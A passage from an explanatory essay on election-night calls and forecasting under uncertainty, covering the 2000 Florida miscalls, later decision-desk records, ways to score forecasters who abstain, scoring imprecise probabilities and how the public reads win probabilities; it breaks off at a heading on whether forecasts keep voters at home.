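The AP refused to call Florida for Bush, and VNS had not called it for him either. The AP had thousands of people collecting votes independently of VNS, and in its count Bush's lead fell from 56,486 at 1:47 to 30,513 at 2:16 and about 19,000 at 2:30. An AP journalist who had covered Florida elections for 11 years looked at what remained in Broward and Palm Beach and told his editors, "You can't do it." The AP held back even though dozens of newspapers were asking why it had no winner and Gore had already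 telephoned Bush to concede. By 3:11 the lead was down to 6,000. The networks had withdrawn their calls by about 4:00, and Bush won the state by 537 votes after weeks of recounts and lawsuits.

### What the reviews recommended

RTI wanted VNS to estimate absentee and outstanding votes better, include all sources of error in its measures of uncertainty, and catch bad data sooner. It also said that the decision rules were wrong for data that arrive continuously, because checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a wrong call, and recommended a sequential rule instead. CBS News' *Election Night* summarises the network's review, which proposed tougher criteria in the closest races and more than one source for vote totals. The review also proposed that anchors tell viewers whether a race was too close to call or there was not enough information to call it. Konner's panel went further and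 told CNN to stop using exit polls to call states. It accepted that this would slow down election night and did not consider that a bad thing.

These proposals address different mistakes. ABC, NBC and Fox promised not to call a state again before all its polls had closed. This rule is sensible because early calls might discourage people from voting, but it would have delayed the call for Gore by only ten minutes. ABC made its call after the Panhandle had finished voting and was just as wrong. Relying on counted votes instead of exit polls would have prevented the call for Gore, but not the call for Bush, which the desks based on counted votes. A second source of vote totals could have prevented the call for Bush. The AP was already offering a special election wire, but none of the networks subscribed to it.

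Raising the critical value is the least reliable fix. A critical value of 3.5 would have prevented the Gore call, but if the standard error was three times as large as VNS thought, it would still have allowed calls with a 12% chance of being wrong.

Some VNS members had threatened not to renew unless they received an adequate explanation of what went wrong (Biemer, Folsom and colleagues, 2003, *An evaluation of procedures and operations used by the Voter News Service*). The owners shut VNS down in January 2003, and Edison and Mitofsky built the replacement. The new system surveyed absentee voters in 13 states, up from the three where VNS had telephoned them.

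The 2004 election was a good test of the shared system, because the exit polls were poor again. They overstated the vote for the Democrat, John Kerry, by more than one standard error in 26 states, and the vote for Bush by that much in only four. Sampling error alone should have produced about eight such states in each direction. The system still produced no wrong calls, because the desks waited for real votes in the close states. The National Press Foundation's *The Vote Count, Exit Polls and How Elections Are Called* reports that the AP left the pool after 2016 and developed its own survey of voters. American newsrooms therefore again have at least two large sources of data that can disagree.

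### The record since then

The AP reports that 99.9% of its calls in 2020 were right, including every presidential and congressional one. It planned to declare winners in more than 7,000 races that year, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean about seven wrong calls. Most of the roughly 520 presidential and congressional races were never in doubt, so its record in the few close ones is better evidence of its accuracy.

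On election night in 2018, the AP wrongly called California's 21st congressional district for the Republican incumbent, David Valadao. California accepts mail ballots that arrive days after the election, and the late ones strongly favoured his opponent, TJ Cox. The AP withdrew its call nearly three weeks later, and Cox won by 862 votes out of about 113,600. As in the call for Bush, ballots the desk had not yet seen gave the trailing candidate a better chance of winning than it believed.

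In 2020, Fox called Arizona for Joe Biden on election night and the AP did so a few hours later, but the networks in the pool waited nine more days. Poynter (2024) reports that each side still thinks it was right. Fox and the AP point out that Biden won. Lenski, whose firm supplies the pool, says his models showed that the remaining mail ballots would strongly favour Donald Trump, and they did. Trussler thinks Fox called the state too early because it assumed that the uncounted mail ballots in Maricopa County, the state's largest, would resemble the counted ones.

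Biden's final margin was 10,457 votes, or 0.3 points, which is inside the AP's limit for withholding a call. His win is weak evidence that the early calls were justified, because a call with a 70% chance of being right will usually turn out right. A better test is whether the information available that night could have supported 99.5% confidence, which seems unlikely given how far the lead fell. CBS judged its own calls more strictly in 2000. It withdrew two other calls that night, for New Mexico and for a Senate race in Washington State, and its review counted both as errors because the desk had made them too early, even though both named the eventual winner.

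A similar dispute arose over Pennsylvania's Senate race in 2024. The AP declared the Republican David McCormick the winner two days after the election, while the Democratic incumbent, Bob Casey, was still waiting for more ballots. McCormick's lead then shrank to about 0.2 points, small enough to trigger an automatic recount. The AP's call was right, and Casey conceded two weeks after it. But a lead that exceeds a desk's 0.5-point limit at the time of a call can still shrink to well below 0.5 points, so the desk would do better to apply the limit to its forecast of the final margin.

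## Comparing with forecasters who always pick a winner

A decision desk that leaves a close race open can't be wrong about it, so its record isn't directly comparable with that of a pundit who names a winner in every race. Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, depends on how much a forecaster knows, but she can also raise it by skipping the hard races.

In Crane and Martin's polling example, with λ at 10 and an error level of 5%, a forecaster who always names the poll leader is right in 86.3% of races. One who follows their rule is right in 97.8% of her calls, but in only 40.2% of races if abstentions count as failures. The way abstentions are counted therefore determines which forecaster looks better, even though both use the same polls and model and name the same candidate whenever both make a call.

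### The picks that abstaining gives up

The two forecasters differ only in the races where one of them abstains. The table splits 1,000 races in Crane and Martin's model into those with and without an abstention, and gives the results of naming the poll leader in each group.

| | Races | Leader wins | Leader loses | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races the rule calls | 411 | 402 | 9 | 2.2% |
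| Races in which it abstains | 589 | 461 | 128 | 21.8% |
| All races | 1,000 | 863 | 137 | 13.7% |

The bottom row comes from the same integral as the rule's own error rate, extended up to a poll share of one half:

0.2 × [ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−5))] = 0.2 × (0.6931 − 0.0067) = 0.1373.

The rule picks the wrong winner in 0.89% of all races, so the races it skips account for the other 12.84% that a forecaster who always picks would get wrong. Integrating over the skipped races alone gives the same figure, 0.2 × (0.6931 − 0.0513) = 0.1284. Since the rule skips 58.9% of races, 21.8% of the forgone picks (0.1284/0.5889) would have been wrong and 78.2% would have been right.

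Suppose a wrong call carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of a. The average penalty per race is 0.1373 for always picking and 0.0089 + 0.5889a for following the rule. These are equal when a is 0.218, so the rule beats always picking only if a wrong call is more than about 4.6 times as bad as an abstention.

This break-even point is the same for every λ large enough for the rule to allow any calls. A larger λ makes the curve steeper and leaves fewer races in doubt, but those races have the same mix of odds, from even to 19 to 1, so the share of them that the poll leader loses stays at ln(1.9)/ln(19), or 0.218. The break-even point does depend on how often each poll result occurs. If poll shares always fell between 40% and 60%, with λ at 10, the rule would never allow a call, and the poll leader would lose 38% of the time. Abstaining in every race would then be better than always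 picking the leader if an abstention counted as less than 0.38 of a wrong call.

The figure of 0.22 comes from comparing only two policies, and another policy may be better than both. Under Chow's rule, a forecaster who knows the penalty for an abstention, *a*, should call a race whenever the chance of error is below *a*. A 5% threshold is therefore right only if *a* is 0.05. The next table gives the total penalty per 100 races.

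| Cost of an abstention | Always picking | 5% rule | Threshold set by Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.10 | 13.7 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.20 | 13.7 | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.30 | 13.7 | 18.6 | 12.1 |

When an abstention carries a penalty of 0.3, always picking a winner scores much better than the 5% rule, because the rule is too strict for someone who minds abstentions that much. She would do better than with either approach by calling races in which the favourite has at least a 70% chance and abstaining in the rest.

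### Comparing at the same call rate

Often nobody has said how much worse a wrong call is than no call. Readers can still tell whether a forecaster has a lower error rate because she knows more or because she is more cautious by comparing forecasters at the same call rate. If the forecaster who always picks a winner also publishes probabilities, readers can rank her picks by certainty and keep only the share that the other forecaster calls. In the polling example, that is the top 41%, and 2.2% of those picks are wrong, the same as for the forecaster who abstains.

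If the forecaster who always picks a winner publishes only names, the reader can compare the two forecasters on the races that the abstaining forecaster called. That comparison favours the abstaining forecaster, since she will have called the races she felt sure about. It is also useful to check the races she skipped. If the other forecaster was right in nearly all of them, the abstentions were probably too cautious.

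Comparing forecasters at a single call rate can be unrepresentative, so machine-learning researchers often plot the share of calls that are wrong at every call rate. In the polling example, 2.2% of calls are wrong when the forecaster calls 41% of races, 3.5% when she calls 56%, 6.0% when she calls 72%, and 13.7% when she calls every race. If one forecaster's curve is below another's throughout, she is better at any call rate. If the curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on how many races the reader wants called.

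Researchers who want a single number usually take the area under this curve, which is its average height. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected error if someone picked the required call rate at random, with every rate equally likely. Hardly anyone chooses a call rate that way. The area can also mislead because it gives the most weight to mistakes in the forecaster's most certain calls. A mistake in the most certain call raises the error at every call rate, and raises it most at low call rates, where the error is averaged over fewer calls. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites the area as a weighted sum of the mistakes. With 20 races, a mistake in the most certain call has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, which is 72 times the weight of 1/20 given to a mistake in the least certain call.

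Suppose two forecasters each rank ten races by how sure they are of the winner. Anna is wrong only in the race she felt surest about, while Beth is wrong in the five she felt least sure about.

| | Wrong picks | Area, using error among calls | Area, using overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 of 10 | 29.3% | 10% |
| Beth | 5 of 10 | 17.7% | 15% |

Lower is better, so Beth, who did no better than a coin toss, beats Anna on the usual area. Traub and colleagues propose the measure in the last column, which uses the overall error rate instead of the error among calls. A mistake in the most certain of ten calls then counts ten times as much as one in the least certain, instead of 29 times, and Anna has the better score.

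Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring a classifier's confidence on six image data sets. On five of the six, switching from the usual area to the new measure changed which methods made the top three. On one data set of small photographs, the usual area gave a better score to a method that was worse both at classifying the images and at ranking its own mistakes. The better method made 446 mistakes, but a handful among its most confident answers dominated its score. Those images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the usual area may partly be measuring errors in the labels.

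Still, Anna isn't the better forecaster for every purpose. Someone who wanted calls in only half the races would get one wrong call in five from Anna and none from Beth. An average over all call rates can't show which forecaster is better at the rate a user needs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* describes a 2026 experiment in which one method was ahead when it answered 50–70% of cases but behind at 80%. Its area was favourable, but it was the wrong choice for a user who needed answers in 80% of cases.

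*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, identifies a further limit of the measure that Traub and colleagues propose. If two methods make the same predictions, and so have the same accuracy, but rank those predictions differently, the new area orders the methods exactly as an older measure does. The older measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Agreement between the two measures is therefore not independent confirmation in such comparisons. A forecaster who knows roughly how many calls she'll make should look only at the corresponding part of the curve, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial area for such cases.

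### When some mistakes matter more

Every measure so far gives a wrong call in a presidential race the same weight as one in a county race. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives different weights to a language model's wrong answers. Half of its 15,000 questions have no definite answer because something is missing or a premise is false. Language models judged the questions four at a time, choosing the one where a failure would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. Lei and colleagues used these choices to estimate a separate loss, L, for a wrong answer to each question.

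In their scheme, a right answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L, and refusing a question that has an answer loses 2. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, it should answer when

p ≥ (L − 2)/(1 + L).

The model should answer if its chance of being right is at least 50% when L is 5, or about 86% when L is 20. Lei and colleagues rank a model's responses by confidence, calculate the average score at every call rate, and take the area under the resulting curve. They prove that two systems with the same accuracy can differ on this measure when their mistakes carry different penalties.

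Among the 20 models tested, the best problem solvers often did not get the highest overall scores. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini declined 92% of the questions that had no answer, while GPT declined only 62%. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.82 overall and GPT scored 0.73. Letting models reason at length before responding made them better at the answerable questions but worse at declining the unanswerable ones, with no consistent effect on the overall score.

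The ranking depends on the mix of questions, and a test in which half the questions have no answer rewards caution more than most real use would. The penalties are also only as reliable as the judges' opinions of harm. But the basic idea applies directly to elections. A desk could set a much higher penalty for a wrong presidential call than for a wrong call in a safe House seat, and so require more certainty before calling the presidential race.

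### How much credit an abstention deserves

An evaluator can give abstentions partial credit instead of penalizing them. One simple scheme, discounted accuracy, gives a forecast that names k candidates 1/k of a point if the winner is among them and nothing otherwise. A correct call earns 1 point, and an abstention in a two-candidate race, which counts as naming both candidates, earns half a point.

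*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this scheme from a betting game. The bookmaker accepts bets only on single names and pays 1 for a correct bet. A forecaster with k names on her list can choose one at random. If the winner is on the list, she has a 1/k chance of naming him, whoever he is. No other way of choosing guarantees her as high a chance, so the list is worth 1/k to a bettor who cares only about average winnings.

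Zaffalon and colleagues then explain why half a point seems too little for a correct two-name list. Suppose one physician always lists both possible diagnoses and another tosses a coin to choose one. Both average half a point per patient, but the first is honest about not knowing. She also scores the same every time, while the coin-tosser gets 1 or 0, so anyone who dislikes variable results should prefer her. The paper models this dislike with a utility function, which converts points into their value to the person using the predictions. In the resulting measure, called utility-discounted accuracy, a right single answer is still worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, but they suggest raising the value of a correct two-name list from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

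With two outcomes, abstaining scores higher than always picking if the credit for an abstention exceeds the accuracy the picks would have had in the skipped cases. (Zaffalon and colleagues state this condition backwards at one point, but their results agree with the correct version.) In the polling example, 78.2% of the skipped picks would have been right, so the credit has to be above 0.782.

| Credit for an abstention | How many times worse a wrong call is | Always picking | 5% rule |
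|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.863 | 0.697 |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 0.863 | 0.785 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.863 | 0.873 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.863 | 0.962 |

The second column restates the credit in the terms of Chow's rule, as losses relative to a right call. With a credit of 0.65, an abstention loses 0.35 and a wrong call loses 1, or 2.9 times as much. A news desk that wants 99.5% certainty implicitly gives an abstention a credit of 0.995. Credits of 0.65 and 0.8 are therefore modest by the standards of election night, and moving from one to the other is enough to change which forecaster scores highest.

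Real tests show the same sensitivity to the credit given for abstaining. Zaffalon and colleagues compared naive Bayes, which always gives one answer, with the naive credal classifier, which abstains when its models disagree. On a two-class chess data set, the credal classifier gave a single answer in 2% of cases after five training examples and in 85% after 150. When it abstained, naive Bayes was right between 59% and 65% of the time. With a credit of 0.65 per abstention, the credal classifier came out slightly ahead, but with 0.6, naive Bayes would have come out ahead.

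Corani and Mignatti found something similar when predicting marmot burrows. The best of their three credal methods was the one that abstained least when the credit for abstaining was 0.65, and the one that abstained most when the credit was 0.8 and there were at least 60 training examples. The version based on the experts' opinions never came first. Corani and Mignatti suspect that this was partly because the scoring treats all mistakes alike, although missing a burrow is probably worse than predicting one that isn't there.

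Dislike of variable results is also a weaker reason to abstain when a forecaster makes many predictions. Zaffalon and colleagues calculated the honest physician's advantage over the coin-tosser when the user cares about the total score over several patients. Under one standard utility function, with two possible diagnoses, the advantage is greatest at two patients and then shrinks towards zero, because luck averages out. Unlike a patient with one diagnosis, a news agency that calls thousands of races doesn't need to abstain to steady its score. It abstains because a wrong call does more harm than a right call does good, and it should choose the credit for abstaining on that basis.

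Until recently, evaluators mostly followed convention in choosing how much credit to give a correct list of names. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, know of no earlier practical method for finding out how much credit a particular user would give. In their method, the user sees the results of two classifiers and chooses the one she prefers. The first might always name one answer and be right in 80% of cases. The second might give a correct single answer in 65% of cases and a two-name list that includes the correct answer in another 20%. If she values such a list at 0.75 of a correct single answer, she should be indifferent, because 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80. If she prefers the second classifier, she values the list at more than 0.75.

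Each time an editor chooses between two classifiers, her reply halves the range of possible values, which starts at 0.5 to 1. Five consistent replies narrow it to a width of less than 0.02. She may find it easier to choose between two track records than to say how many times worse a wrong call is than silence. The choice of cases needs care, because if the examples showed the single-answer classifier only where it was right, nobody would prefer the other one.

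*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to forecasters who publish different kinds of prediction. Its measure applies to single answers, probabilities and sets of probabilities, and here too the user chooses the trade-off between being right and being precise.

### Scoring a range of probabilities

A forecaster with several models may want to publish a range, such as a 50–70% chance of rain, instead of a list of outcomes. Evaluators have good ways to score a single probability. One is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), so lower is better. If the forecaster believes the chance is 60%, stating 60% gives her an expected score of 0.24, and stating 70% gives her 0.25. She always gets the best expected score by stating what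 she believes, and scores with this property are called strictly proper.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no scoring rule that gives a single real number can be strictly proper for forecasts made of a lower and an upper probability. Under any such rule, some forecasters will have no positive reason to report their true range.

A forecaster who has only a range of probabilities can't always tell which report is better for her. Suppose she believes only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%, and has to give one number for a Brier score, where lower is better. If she states 50%, her expected score is 0.25 whatever the true chance. If she states 60%, it is 0.26 when the true chance is 50% and 0.22 when it is 70%. Neither report is better under every probability she considers possible. She'll say 50% if she wants to guard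 against the worst case and 60% if she averages over the range, but either number is more precise than her belief.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem against the philosopher Jim Joyce. Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of how close they are to the truth, and that a set of probabilities is the right way to represent them. They argue that he can't hold both views, because no score of closeness to the truth would make an imprecise believer's own set of probabilities her best report.

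Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) give a more practical reply in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They point out that forecasts usually have users, who must turn a range of probabilities into a decision, perhaps by averaging them or planning for the worst one. If the forecaster knows which method the user will apply, she can resolve her own indecision the same way. But knowing the exact method can remove her reason to get the width of the range right. If the user will take the midpoint, for example, 50–70% and 40–80% earn the same score.

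Singh and colleagues' solution is to choose the user's method of settling the ambiguity at random, and to tell the forecaster only how likely each method is. Suppose her true range is 50% to 70%, and the user will take either the bottom or the top of whatever range she reports. She does best with a range that starts at 50% if the user takes the bottom, and with one that ends at 70% if the user takes the top. Since she doesn't know which it will be, her best report is the true range. Singh and colleagues prove that a suitably randomised score is strictly proper for sets of probabilities. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, and they get the same impossibility when the user and the forecaster can't communicate. The drawback is that the forecaster has to accept the user's ways of settling the ambiguity when deciding what to report.

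Calls and abstentions are easier to score than ranges. If abstaining earns a credit of 0.65, a forecaster with a single probability does best to call the winner when the favourite's chance is above 65% and to abstain otherwise. A forecaster who believes only that the chance is between 50% and 70% still can't tell whether to call, because that range includes 65%. She needs another rule, such as calling only when every model puts the chance above the threshold. Crane and Martin apply this rule through their upper probability.

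### Race ratings and seasonal outlooks

American race raters, who sort contests into categories such as "safe", "likely" and "lean", differ in whether they pick a winner in every contest. In its final ratings for the 2024 presidential election, the Cook Political Report left seven states as toss-ups: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Sabato's Crystal Ball, at the University of Virginia, picked a winner in all 56 contests (the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the five congressional districts that award their own electoral votes) and predicted that Kamala Harris would win by 276 electoral votes to 262.

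| | Calls | Wrong calls | Error among calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook Political Report | 49 | 0 | 0% |
| Sabato's Crystal Ball | 56 | 4 | 7.1% |

Both forecasters were right in all 49 contests that they both called. They differed only on the seven toss-ups, all of which Donald Trump won. The Crystal Ball picked him to win Arizona, Georgia and North Carolina and to lose the other four, so it made four wrong calls. In hindsight, leaving all seven open was better unless an abstention is penalized more than 4/7 as heavily as a wrong call.

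This comparison is little evidence of either rater's skill, because the seven results were far from independent. A rater would have made no errors by picking Trump in all seven states and seven errors by picking Harris. The comparison does show that Cook's perfect record and the Crystal Ball's four errors reflect different policies on close states rather than any disagreement about the rest of the map.

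The US Climate Prediction Center abstains for some areas on its seasonal outlook maps. It divides past temperatures and rainfall into three equally common categories (below, near and above normal). Where its forecasters see a reason to favour one category, they give it a higher probability. Elsewhere they mark the map "equal chances", which gives each category a definite probability of one third, just as a 50-50 election forecast gives each candidate a probability of one half.

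The Center measures its outlooks with the Heidke skill score, which compares the share of correct forecasts with the third that guessing would get right:

score = 100 × (share correct − 1/3) / (2/3).

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and a guesser scores 0 on average. The Center calculates the score with and without the "equal chances" areas, counting each of those areas as one third correct when it includes them. Suppose a forecaster covers 200 places, favours a category in 120 of them and is right in 60. Without the other 80 places, she is right half the time and scores 25. With them, her share correct is (60 + 80/3)/200, or 43.3%, and she scores 15. The second score is always the first multiplied by the call rate, here 25 × 60%.

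The two scores reward opposite habits. Suppose she had favoured a category only in the 20 places where she was surest and had been right in 14. Her score without "equal chances" would rise to 55, but her score with them would fall to 5.5. She can raise the first score by skipping every difficult place, and the second, which is discounted accuracy with three outcomes, by naming a category wherever one has even slightly more than a one-third chance. Either score is easy to misread without the other, or without the call rate that connects them.

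Comparing forecasts with random guesses can also make a forecaster who always picks look more skilled than they are. Average temperatures have risen, so a season is now above normal more than a third of the time in much of the United States. A forecaster who marked the whole map "above normal" every season would usually earn a positive temperature score without knowing anything about the coming season. A fairer test would compare the Center with that forecaster instead of with a random guesser.

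### Abstaining for some dates but not others

A forecast often covers several future dates, such as the weather on each of the next ten days, and may be reliable for only some of them. Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting*, study how a forecaster should abstain when predicting several dates. A forecaster who decides separately for each date may predict only Monday, Wednesday and Saturday, which is of little use to someone planning a trip. The paper therefore considers three forms of abstention that avoid gaps.

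- Full abstention means that she forecasts every date or none.
- With partial abstention, she starts at the first date and chooses where to stop.
- With interval abstention, she chooses both where to start and where to stop.

In each form of abstention, the forecaster wants the lowest average error over the dates she forecasts, while covering at least a required share of all dates. Stradiotti and colleagues derive the best rule for each form. For full abstention, she adds up the expected errors over all dates and abstains if the total is above a cutoff. For the other two, she gives herself a fixed reward for each date she covers and chooses the stretch of dates with the lowest total expected error minus total reward. She sets the reward just high enough to reach the required coverage.

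Suppose a road accident has just happened, and a forecaster's expected errors in predicting traffic over the next five hours are 7, 3, 2, 2 and 5. She receives a reward of 4.5 for each hour she forecasts, and subtracting it from the expected errors gives net losses of 2.5, −1.5, −2.5, −2.5 and 0.5. With partial abstention, she has to include the uncertain first hour, so she does best by stopping after the fourth, for a total of −4. With interval abstention, she can skip the first hour and forecast only the second to the fourth, for a total of −6.5.

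Stradiotti and colleagues tested the methods on 24 public data sets, with 6 to 50 future dates to predict. They compared the methods at equal call rates, from 70% to 95%, so that no method could lower its error by forecasting less often. They measured the average squared error over the dates forecast. For full abstention, their method did better overall than three existing ways of judging uncertainty on 22 of the 24 data sets. On average, it reduced the error by 14% compared with two of them and by 19% compared with the third.

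The more flexible forms did better still. Partial abstention reduced the error by another 7% on average, and interval abstention by a further 2%. The last gain is small because uncertainty usually grows with time, so the best stretch to forecast usually starts at the first date. Interval abstention had a clear advantage on two data sets, where it skipped the beginning in nearly 40% of cases. The simplest method, which forecasts the same number of dates every time regardless of how uncertain they are, performed worst.

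These rules address ambiguity but not novelty, and setting the reward requires past series that are exchangeable with the new one.

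## Withholding a call or publishing a probability

Under rules for scoring abstentions, a forecaster either names a winner or doesn't. The main objection to withholding calls is that she could publish her probabilities instead and let readers decide whether the evidence is strong enough for their purposes. The probabilities contain all the information in a call or an abstention, and more.

A reader who knows that Clinton has a 72% chance of winning and Trump 28% can apply any error level she likes. At 5% she would keep both names on her list of possible winners, and at 30% only Clinton's. But someone who knows only that both names are on the list at the 5% level can't tell what the probabilities are, because both would be there whether the race was even or one candidate had a 94% chance.

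### Two users of the same forecast

People who rely on the same probability can sensibly prepare for different winners. Suppose FiveThirtyEight was right to give Clinton a 72% chance of winning in 2016. An importer expects to lose $1 million from higher tariffs if Trump wins, and can insure against the loss for $200,000. Without insurance, its expected loss is 28% × $1 million, or $280,000, so it should insure. A Clinton supporter will want a hotel room in Washington for the inauguration only if Clinton wins. A non-refundable room costs $300 now and will cost $900 after the result. The expected cost of waiting is 72% × $900, or $648, so she should book now.

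The importer should insure if Trump's chance of winning is above 20%, and the supporter should book if Clinton's is above a third. The table gives their best decisions under three forecasts.

| Clinton's chance | Prediction set at a 5% error level | Importer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Clinton, Trump | Insures | Waits |
| 72% | Clinton, Trump | Insures | Books |
| 85% | Clinton, Trump | Does not insure | Books |

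The list is the same in every row, so it can't guide either of them. The forecaster can't solve this by choosing a better error level, because any level assumes one ratio of losses and her readers have many different ones. But a decision desk's announcement is itself the action, so the desk has to choose a threshold even if it also publishes a probability.

### Whether 72% means anything

Crane and Martin would object that the importer is multiplying $1 million by a number with no agreed meaning, because the election happens only once. They say that if FiveThirtyEight is calibrated, the 28% describes its method, not Trump's chance of winning.

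Someone who makes many decisions can rely on the probabilities if the method that produces them is calibrated. If it is, and the importer faces 100 risks like this one, insuring against them all costs $20 million, while going without insurance costs $28 million on average. The importer can compare these costs without settling what 28% means for any single risk. Someone who faces only one such decision has a weaker reason to rely on the number, but she still has to decide, and a list of two possible winners gives her less information than a probability does.

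Finding out whether a forecaster is calibrated takes many elections. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) consider ten independent events, each with a forecast probability of 70%. The standard error of the success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 14 percentage points, so any rate between about 50% and 90% is consistent with calibration. Reducing the standard error to five points would take 84 events, or 336 years of presidential elections held every four years.

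State results help less than their number suggests. Grimmer and colleagues consider a forecaster who predicts N states in each of T elections. If her successes in any two states in the same election have a correlation of ρ, the variance of her observed accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single state. Adding states shrinks only the first term. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.2, one election provides as much information as 1/(0.8/50 + 0.2), or about 4.6, independent results.

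FiveThirtyEight has published a check of its own calibration, based on hundreds of thousands of predictions. Most of these forecast the same races on different dates, and the races came from only a few election years. According to Gelman and colleagues, the check suggests that the site's 20% "really means 14%" in politics, and its 80% means 88%. They warn against making too much of such limited data, but the pattern fits Silver's stated preference for cautious forecasts. A forecaster may lose more reputation from a bold mistake than she gains from a bold success, so she has a reason to keep her probabilities away from 0% and 100%. If 20% means 14%, an importer who insures against a $1 million loss at the stated 20% pays $200,000 to avoid an expected loss of $140,000. The site's sports forecasts, which cover far more events, appear to be calibrated. So people can test probabilities in the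 middle of the scale, but there are too few presidential elections for a good test.

The shortage of elections is equally a problem for the small probabilities that Crane and Martin accept. Gelman and colleagues point out that a one-in-20 event should occur only once in 80 years of presidential elections, so forecasters must make assumptions about extreme polling errors that they can't check directly against past results. Anyone who calls a race at a 5% error level relies on those assumptions.

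Grimmer and colleagues also calculate that a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, for a 95% chance of having a better record than someone tossing a coin. Gelman replies in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* that this calculation ignores the vote margins. Polls and economic conditions made it clear that 1984 would not be close, and a good forecaster deserves more credit for knowing that than for naming the winner of a near-tie. He agrees, however, that results can be used only to identify very bad forecasts, such as those that gave Clinton a 99% chance, and not to rank the reasonable ones.

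### How much the number depends on the model

Crane and Martin's main example of a probability that depends on modelling choices is Silver's October 2016 forecast, which gave Clinton an 85% chance of winning. Other assumptions would have raised that figure to as much as 99.8%.

Gelman and colleagues show that small changes to a forecast can move a candidate's probability of winning by several points. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 expects Joe Biden to win 54% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of two points, and thinks Biden needs 51.7% to win the Electoral College. Biden's expected share is then 1.15 standard deviations above what he needs, so his chance of winning is 87.5%. If his expected share were half a point lower, his chance would be 81.6%. If instead the standard deviation were three points, it would be about 78%. Nobody can forecast a vote share to within half a point,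 so the difference between 82% and 88% means little.

The small probabilities that justify calls are even more sensitive to the assumed size of polling errors. StatsChat (2016) explains that when a probability is close to 0% or 100%, greater uncertainty about the polls must move it away from that limit. If a forecaster discovers that polling errors are twice as large as she assumed, an underdog's chance might rise from 28% to 39% in one race and from 2.3% to 16% in another. If she accepts at most a 5% chance of error, she would have withheld a call in the first race anyway, but her call in the second was about seven times as likely to be wrong as she thought.

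A forecaster who follows Crane and Martin in using several models could publish the range of probabilities, which is more useful than the list she derives from it. Silver's range for Trump was 0.2% to 15%, so the importer's expected loss is at most $150,000 under any of those models, and insurance at $200,000 isn't worth buying. If insurance cost $100,000, it would be worth buying under some of the models but not others, and the importer would have to decide which to trust.

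### How people read a probability

Crane and Martin's case for abstaining is stronger if readers take a probability as a call anyway. Pew Research Center cites the journalist David Leonhardt, who thinks that people understand the odds of repeated dice rolls but treat the odds of a single event as a yes-or-no answer. Journalists also treat probabilities as calls. Morris, in *Election polling on the wrong side*, recalls reports that forecasters such as Silver had "called" 49 states correctly in 2008 and all 50 in 2012, when they had only put the eventual winners ahead. Even forecasters do this, as when Votamatic's author wrote "My forecast was wrong" after Trump won in 2016, although the forecast had given him a chance of around 12%.

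In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how the public reads such numbers. They told 4,151 Americans about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared most of the respondent's views. Each person saw a forecast of that candidate's vote share (between 45% and 55%), the corresponding chance of winning (between 13% and 87%), or both, and then estimated the vote share and the chance of winning. The table gives the average answers to the most favourable forecast.

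| Forecast shown | Expected vote share | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide. Some confused the probability with the vote share, and 8.6% of those who saw only a chance of winning estimated the vote share at almost the same figure. Across all the forecasts, people who saw a probability were about seven points more certain of the winner, on a 100-point scale, than people who saw a vote share.

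But people didn't treat 87% as a certainty. On average, they put the chance at only 70%. Silver objected that the study had found people to be underconfident and said it should not have been published. Gelman saw no evidence of underconfidence, but the last column of the table supports Silver. The study found that people who see a probability overestimate the margin of victory, which is a different mistake from reading the forecast as a call.

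Vote shares are not a safe substitute, because people who saw a forecast of 55% thought the race was not far from even. They may have been further off than the table suggests, because some of them also saw a margin of error of two points, which would put 55% about five standard errors above a tie. If that margin covered every source of error, victory would be almost certain rather than 87% likely. Seeing the margin did not change people's answers.

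Gelman prefers to publish a vote share with its margin of error. He gives the example of a candidate forecast to win 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points. Journalists would traditionally call this a statistical dead heat, but it implies an 84% chance of winning the popular vote. The same forecast can therefore look like a reason to withhold a call or like a confident prediction, and he thinks even someone who understood probability perfectly would have to think hard about the difference.

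### Whether forecasts keep voters at home

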